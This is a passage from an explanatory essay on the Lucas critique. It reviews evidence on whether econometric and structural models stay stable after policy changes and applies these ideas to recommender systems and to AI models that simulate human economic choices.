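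The reduced-form model did far better, but predicting one quarter ahead was easy because each prediction started from the actual figures for the preceding quarters, and inflation rarely moves far in three months. Such short-term accuracy, like that of the forecasters Lucas described, is weak evidence about what another policy would do over several years. The structural models had also fitted badly before 1979, so their poor predictions afterwards may show only that they described the economy poorly from the start.

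Estrella and Fuhrer therefore also tested whether each model's parameters had changed in 1979. If they had not, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance 35 per cent of the time for the reduced form, but only about 0.15 per cent of the time for the structural model with persistent shocks. When they searched for a break at any date, they found one in the reduced form in 1983 that would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The evidence against the structural models was still much stronger.

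Estrella and Fuhrer conclude that a model's theoretical foundations do not guarantee its stability, not that economists should give up on structural models. A structural model can fail after a policy change because it misdescribes what people want, what constrains them or how they form expectations.

### Why the old equations may have survived

An equation can depend on policy only slightly. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, examined how much a change in the central bank's rule would alter the reduced-form equations of artificial economies. Lucas's argument holds in these economies by construction, because people look ahead and know the rule.

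The table applies his formula for a simple version of the model. Each figure is the share of this period's output gap that carries over to the next, which a reduced-form equation would estimate. Under the weak policy, the central bank raises interest rates by 1.1 points for each point of inflation and 0.5 points for each point of the output gap. Under the strong policy, it raises them by 2.5 points and 1 point respectively.

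| How much people look ahead | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Modestly | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| A great deal | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Almost entirely | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Only the bottom row shows a large change, and Rudebusch regards the degree of foresight assumed there as implausible. In the other rows, the central bank more than doubles its response to inflation, but the equation hardly changes. One reason is that households and firms in these rows still behave partly out of inertia. Another is that interest rates have only a modest direct effect on output in the model, so expectations about interest rates don't matter much. When Rudebusch made output more sensitive to interest rates, the reduced-form equations became less stable.

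Rudebusch also ran a more realistic model 5,000 times for each combination of policies he studied, changing the policy rule after 120 quarters. A standard statistical test, applied at the correct date, typically detected a break in about 6 per cent of runs and never in more than 15.8 per cent. The test would detect a break in 5 per cent of runs even if nothing had changed. The estimated equations were also similar before and after the change, so he attributes the result mainly to the change having small effects and not to a weak test.

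### Tests that miss real breaks

Other economists blame the tests. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) also simulated an economy in which the critique matters, and found that a common test for it could not detect this in small samples. Mollick's encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique* notes that Lindé gave the test the best possible conditions for detecting a policy change.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, pointed out that standard tests for whether an equation has changed assume that its random errors are equally large before and after a policy change. But a change of policy can also make the economy calmer, as the American economy became in the 1980s, and the tests are then less likely to detect that the equation has changed. Lubik and Surico simulated a change in policy and compared a standard test with one that allows the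 size of the errors to change.

| Simulated case | Breaks detected by the standard test | Breaks detected by the corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation equation | 9% | 45% |
| Output equation | 3% | 17% |
| Inflation equation, with 150 quarters of data on each side | 19% | 78% |
| Inflation equation, with a milder change of policy | 10% | 23% |

When a test finds a real break only 9 per cent of the time, a negative result is almost no evidence of stability. Suppose an economist thinks the inflation equation is as likely to have changed as not. If the standard test finds no break, the chance that the equation is stable rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. With the corrected test, it would rise to 63 per cent.

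Lubik and Surico then applied both kinds of test to American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test detected no break in the output or inflation equations, but the corrected one detected breaks in both. They dated the inflation break to 1981 and the output break to 1983. These dates fit the change in monetary policy, though other changes in the same years could have contributed.

They disagree with Rudebusch partly about how much policy changed. In their main simulation, the central bank at first raises interest rates by 0.4 points for each point of inflation, and after the change by 1.5. Estimates of this response before 1980 are often below 1, but a response that weak makes Rudebusch's model unstable, so he raised it to 1.1. He may have left out the part of the change that mattered most.

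*An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) reviewed the earlier statistical literature and found that support for the critique disappeared once it discounted studies with questionable models. The later work on weak tests makes this finding less persuasive, because a review cannot recover effects that the original tests could not detect. Even so, reduced-form equations did not break down in 1979 as completely as a strict reading of Lucas might suggest.

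The parameters that structural models assume are fixed have not been reliably stable. When economists refit a standard model on the data available to policymakers in the 1970s, most of its parameters drift, including the strength of habits and the response of working hours to wages, both of which the model treats as tastes.

### When people expect the model to change policy

Structural models may also give wrong estimates because people know that policymakers will use them. In *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, Chemla and Hennessy (2019) point out that economists usually estimate a structural model as though everyone expected the present policy to last. But if economists are estimating the model to advise on a new policy, people have reason to expect a change, and their present behaviour already reflects that expectation.

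Chemla and Hennessy's main illustration is the American corporate tax cut of 2017. Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits, so a high tax rate makes borrowing attractive. A company that expects the rate to fall borrows less in advance. An economist who assumes that companies expect the old rate to continue will attribute their low borrowing to a very high cost of bankruptcy. In their calibrated example, this mistake makes the estimated cost of bankruptcy eight times too high, although the economist's model of the company is otherwise correct.

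An analyst could make the same mistake with a recommender. Suppose a viewer would like to see three videos a day on some subject, but watches half a video fewer for each one she expects a new algorithm to show her. The analyst assumes she expects no change, and so takes the number she watches as the number she wants. If she expects the new algorithm to show her two, she watches 3 − (½ × 2) = 2. The analyst concludes that she wants two, and the new algorithm shows her two. Because her expectation was right, the analyst can't detect the error from the data.

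Chemla and Hennessy propose, as a remedy, that the analyst look for a policy consistent with people's expectations of it. Suppose the viewer expects the analyst to get the answer right and so watches 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 videos. The analyst first assumes that the viewer expects no change and estimates that she wants 1.5. But if she expected to be shown 1.5, she would be holding back by 0.75, so the next estimate is 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. Repeating the calculation gives 2.625, then about 2.81, and the estimates approach 3.

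This remedy requires people to predict what the analyst will do, and the analyst to know how strongly they respond. Ordinary viewers probably don't know enough about a company's plans to do this, but people who earn a living from making videos might, because they have a good reason to find out what the next algorithm will favour.

### Changes too small to look like a new policy

Policymakers often want to predict the effects of changes much smaller than that of 1979, such as a slightly higher interest rate for a few months. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, asked when a reduced-form forecast is good enough for this. In their model, people cannot see which policy the central bank is following, so they gradually work out from its actions whether the policy has changed.

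An unusual decision by the central bank can have two effects. Its direct effect is what would happen if everyone thought the old policy was still in force. A model fitted to old data can predict this effect. Its "expectations-formation" effect arises if the decision convinces people that there is a new policy, the case that concerned Lucas. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effects are small enough, compared with their usual variation, that people have little reason to suspect a new policy.

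They measure this by dividing the intervention's accumulated direct effect by the normal standard deviation of such effects over the same period. A value close to 2 means the forecast may be unreliable. The table gives examples for the simple case in which each month's surprise has a lasting effect of the same size. One unit is the standard deviation of a normal month's surprise, and the normal variation grows with the square root of the number of months.

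| Intervention | Total effect | Normal variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surprise of 2 units, judged over 16 months | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A surprise of 0.5 units every month for 4 months | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A surprise of 0.5 units every month for 16 months | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| A surprise of 0.5 units every month for 64 months | 32 | 8 | 4 |

A small but persistent intervention can therefore be more disruptive than a large but brief one, as Leeper and Zha found in their simulations. This is because persistence is better evidence of a new policy. For example, someone might think there is a 5 per cent chance that monthly surprises now average 0.5 units instead of zero. She should raise this to about 28 per cent after 16 months of 0.5-unit surprises, but lower it to about 2 per cent after a single 2-unit surprise and 15 months with none.

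Leeper and Zha found that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest in this sense but can still have effects large enough to matter. A reduced-form model can be useful for these decisions even if it would fail after a real change of policy.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the interest rates that would have best stabilised the American economy in 2006 and 2007. One of their methods requires the central bank to surprise people every quarter. The recommended path needed large surprises several quarters in a row, and Kitagawa and Martinalli acknowledge that people might have stopped being surprised.

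Their other method uses policy announcements and follows 2023 work by McKay and Wolf and by Barnichon and Mesters. If economists have seen how people respond to news about what policy will be next quarter, next year and so on, they can combine these responses to predict the effect of a new rule, including its effect on expectations. In a large class of models, this avoids the Lucas critique without requiring a full account of people's tastes. It is hard to find enough separate announcements, though, and Kitagawa and Martinalli had only three.

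AI developers could produce this kind of evidence more easily than central banks can. The researchers who told some listeners that a music player tracked likes, and others that it tracked listening time, in effect randomized an announcement. A company could similarly tell randomly chosen users how it will use their ratings next week or next month, as long as what it tells them is true. It could then use Leeper and Zha's idea to help decide which product changes need such an experiment.

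### Whether the spread of AI is modest

Many changes to AI products are probably small, such as a slightly different ranking of search results or somewhat shorter chatbot answers. These changes give users little reason to rethink how the system works, so a model fitted to last month's feedback should predict their response reasonably well.

Such changes can still add up. If a platform pushes its feed in the same direction by half a unit every month, the ratio in the table reaches 2 after 16 months.

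The arrival of AI assistants in ordinary life does not look modest, because it is lasting and highly visible and changes both what people can do and what they expect. An assistant that remembers its user or acts on her behalf also gives her new reasons to think about what it learns from her. Nobody can calculate Leeper and Zha's ratio for such a product, because the ratio requires a record of how much such effects normally vary, and no earlier period had comparable assistants.

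Modesty in Leeper and Zha's sense is also not enough for models of preferences. It protects a forecast against changes in what people believe about the policy, which was enough for their purposes. But a feed can change people's habits or tastes without their noticing that the algorithm is different. The users in India who received random posts, for example, changed how they shared posts without knowing about the experiment. Unnoticed influence may be more worrying in some ways, since people cannot try to correct it.

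### Predicting individual choices

Structural models of individual choices can be easier to check, because researchers can run an experiment and compare the results with the model's predictions. Researchers did this for two of the structural models described earlier. The model of Netflix viewing predicted the results well, but the model of phone use wrongly implied that the effect of time limits would grow.

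Both models represented the reasons for people's choices, but only the Netflix model used evidence about the kind of change it was predicting. The phone model's estimates of habits came largely from data on payments rather than limits.

*XChoice* (2026) compares the trade-offs behind human and AI decisions. Qi and colleagues used a survey of how 4,307 Americans spent a day, divided into four categories: work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. Their structural model gives each activity a weight that depends on traits such as the person's age, income and education. Each activity's share of the day is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights, so more time for one activity always means less for the others.

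They changed the mix of people in the data and measured how much the estimates moved compared with those from an ordinary linear regression.

| Change in the mix of people | Relative change in structural estimates | Relative change in regression estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Age | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Race | 14.9% | 75.2% |
| Living with a spouse | 10.9% | 37.2% |

The structural estimates were between about two and five times as stable. This is an advantage when a developer applies a model to a different population, but stability doesn't show how well the model would predict behaviour after a policy change. Stable estimates can also be wrong, since a model that gave every person the same fixed weights would be perfectly stable but would miss every difference between them.

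The structural estimates also helped show which of people's trade-offs AI models misjudge, though not how to correct the errors. Qi and colleagues asked five language models, now superseded, to plan a day as various people in the survey might. Among real people, living with a spouse was associated with less time at work relative to "other" activities, with an estimated weight of −0.24. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the weight was +0.05. The researchers then gave two of the models relevant academic research to read. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between GPT-4o's weights and those of married people rose from 0.28 to 0.74, but the match for DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.70 to −0.02.

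### AI models as stand-ins for people

Some economists hope to replace explicit models of behaviour with AI systems that answer as people would. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) presents this partly as an answer to the Lucas critique. Traditional simulations give each person fixed rules, which may fail when policy changes. An AI model can read a description of the new policy and choose accordingly.

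Saxena and colleagues compared ten decision models, a new class of AI systems, with eight large language models in three settings where they already had data on human choices. A decision model reads a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. It doesn't write out any reasoning, so it is fast and cheap to run. The results below are for the four leading decision models.

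| Setting | Human data | Match with the spread of human answers | Match with the most typical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | Survey answers from 1,000 American households about a 10 per cent rise or fall in earnings | Decision models better | No consistent difference |
| Economic games | Choices about sharing, trust and risk | Decision models better in 79 of 80 comparisons | Language models better |
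| Choice of job | Applicants to a call centre choosing between flexible and standard work at different wages | Decision models better | Not measured |

The improvement was large in the spending survey. The researchers used a measure on which a perfect match scores 0 and giving all seven answers equal probability scores 0.66. Most of the language models scored between 1.22 and 2.47 because they kept repeating a few answers. The leading decision models all scored below 0.66.

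The job experiment comes closest of the three to testing a policy change, because it shows how choices respond to wages. As the flexible job paid less, the share of real applicants who chose it fell gradually. The decision models reproduced this gradual response, while the language models tended to switch abruptly between jobs. The best decision model's average distance from the human results was 1.14, about a quarter less than the best language model's 1.55.

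Between 25 and 30 per cent of the real applicants seem to have chosen at random because they weren't paying attention. Saxena and colleagues corrected for this inattention before making the comparison, and the AI models showed very little of it. A prediction of actual behaviour would have to include it. For example, if 90 per cent of attentive applicants prefer the flexible job and 30 per cent of all applicants choose at random, only 78 per cent of applicants overall will choose it.

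It is also unclear how much the models were predicting, because they were trained after the studies appeared and may have learned from the results, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge. None of the three settings compares a prediction with what people did after a policy that was new when the model made the prediction. An AI model can change its answer when given a description of a new policy, but it still bases that answer on how people reacted in the past. It may therefore predict reactions well when a wage is new, but badly when the work is of a kind that nobody has done before.

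The low cost of decision models could make such tests more common. Saxena and colleagues estimate that simulating 10,000 people over 50 periods with one of the leading decision models would take 4.5 to 13.5 hours and cost $3 to $9. Even the cheaper language models would take more than a day and cost $25 to $70. A company could afford to simulate users' responses to every planned update, record the predictions, and compare them with what users do to learn which kinds of change the simulation handles well.

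### When a structural model helps

A structural model is useful only if it has the right mechanism. Suppose a listener enjoys a song (1) but dislikes the many similar songs that follow a like (−2), so she presses the like button 27 per cent of the time. If the platform plans to halve the number of similar songs, a reduced-form model fitted to her likes predicts no change. A structural model with these values predicts that the rate will rise to 50 per cent, because a like will be worth 1 − 1 = 0 to her.

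| What is really the case | Reduced-form prediction | Structural prediction | Actual like rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys the song and dislikes the flood | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| She has grown tired of the song and ignores the flood | 27% | 50% | 27% |
| Since the platform collected its data, she has stopped minding the similar songs | 27% | 50% | 73% |

In the middle row, the structural model does worse than a model with no theory. Estrella and Fuhrer's structural models may have failed for a similar reason, because they assumed more foresight than people had. In the bottom row, the mechanism was right when the platform collected its data, but her preferences have changed since. The structural model's prediction is 23 percentage points too low, but still closer than the reduced form's.

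The model must also represent the planned change. This model contains a value for the flood, so it can predict the effect of halving the flood. If the platform replaced the like button with an assistant that asks her what she wants to hear, the model could not predict her answers. The developer would need to try the assistant on some users first, and a structural model could then help predict how they would respond to later changes in it.

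A structural model may not be worth building for a modest change, since a reduced-form prediction is simpler and often just as good. It is most likely to be worth building for a larger change of a familiar kind, such as paying for ratings or recommending different titles, over a period too short for people's tastes to change much. Even then, a developer should make the prediction before the change and check it on a randomly chosen group of users. A correct prediction would support using the model for similar changes, but not for predicting how people are affected by using an AI assistant for years.
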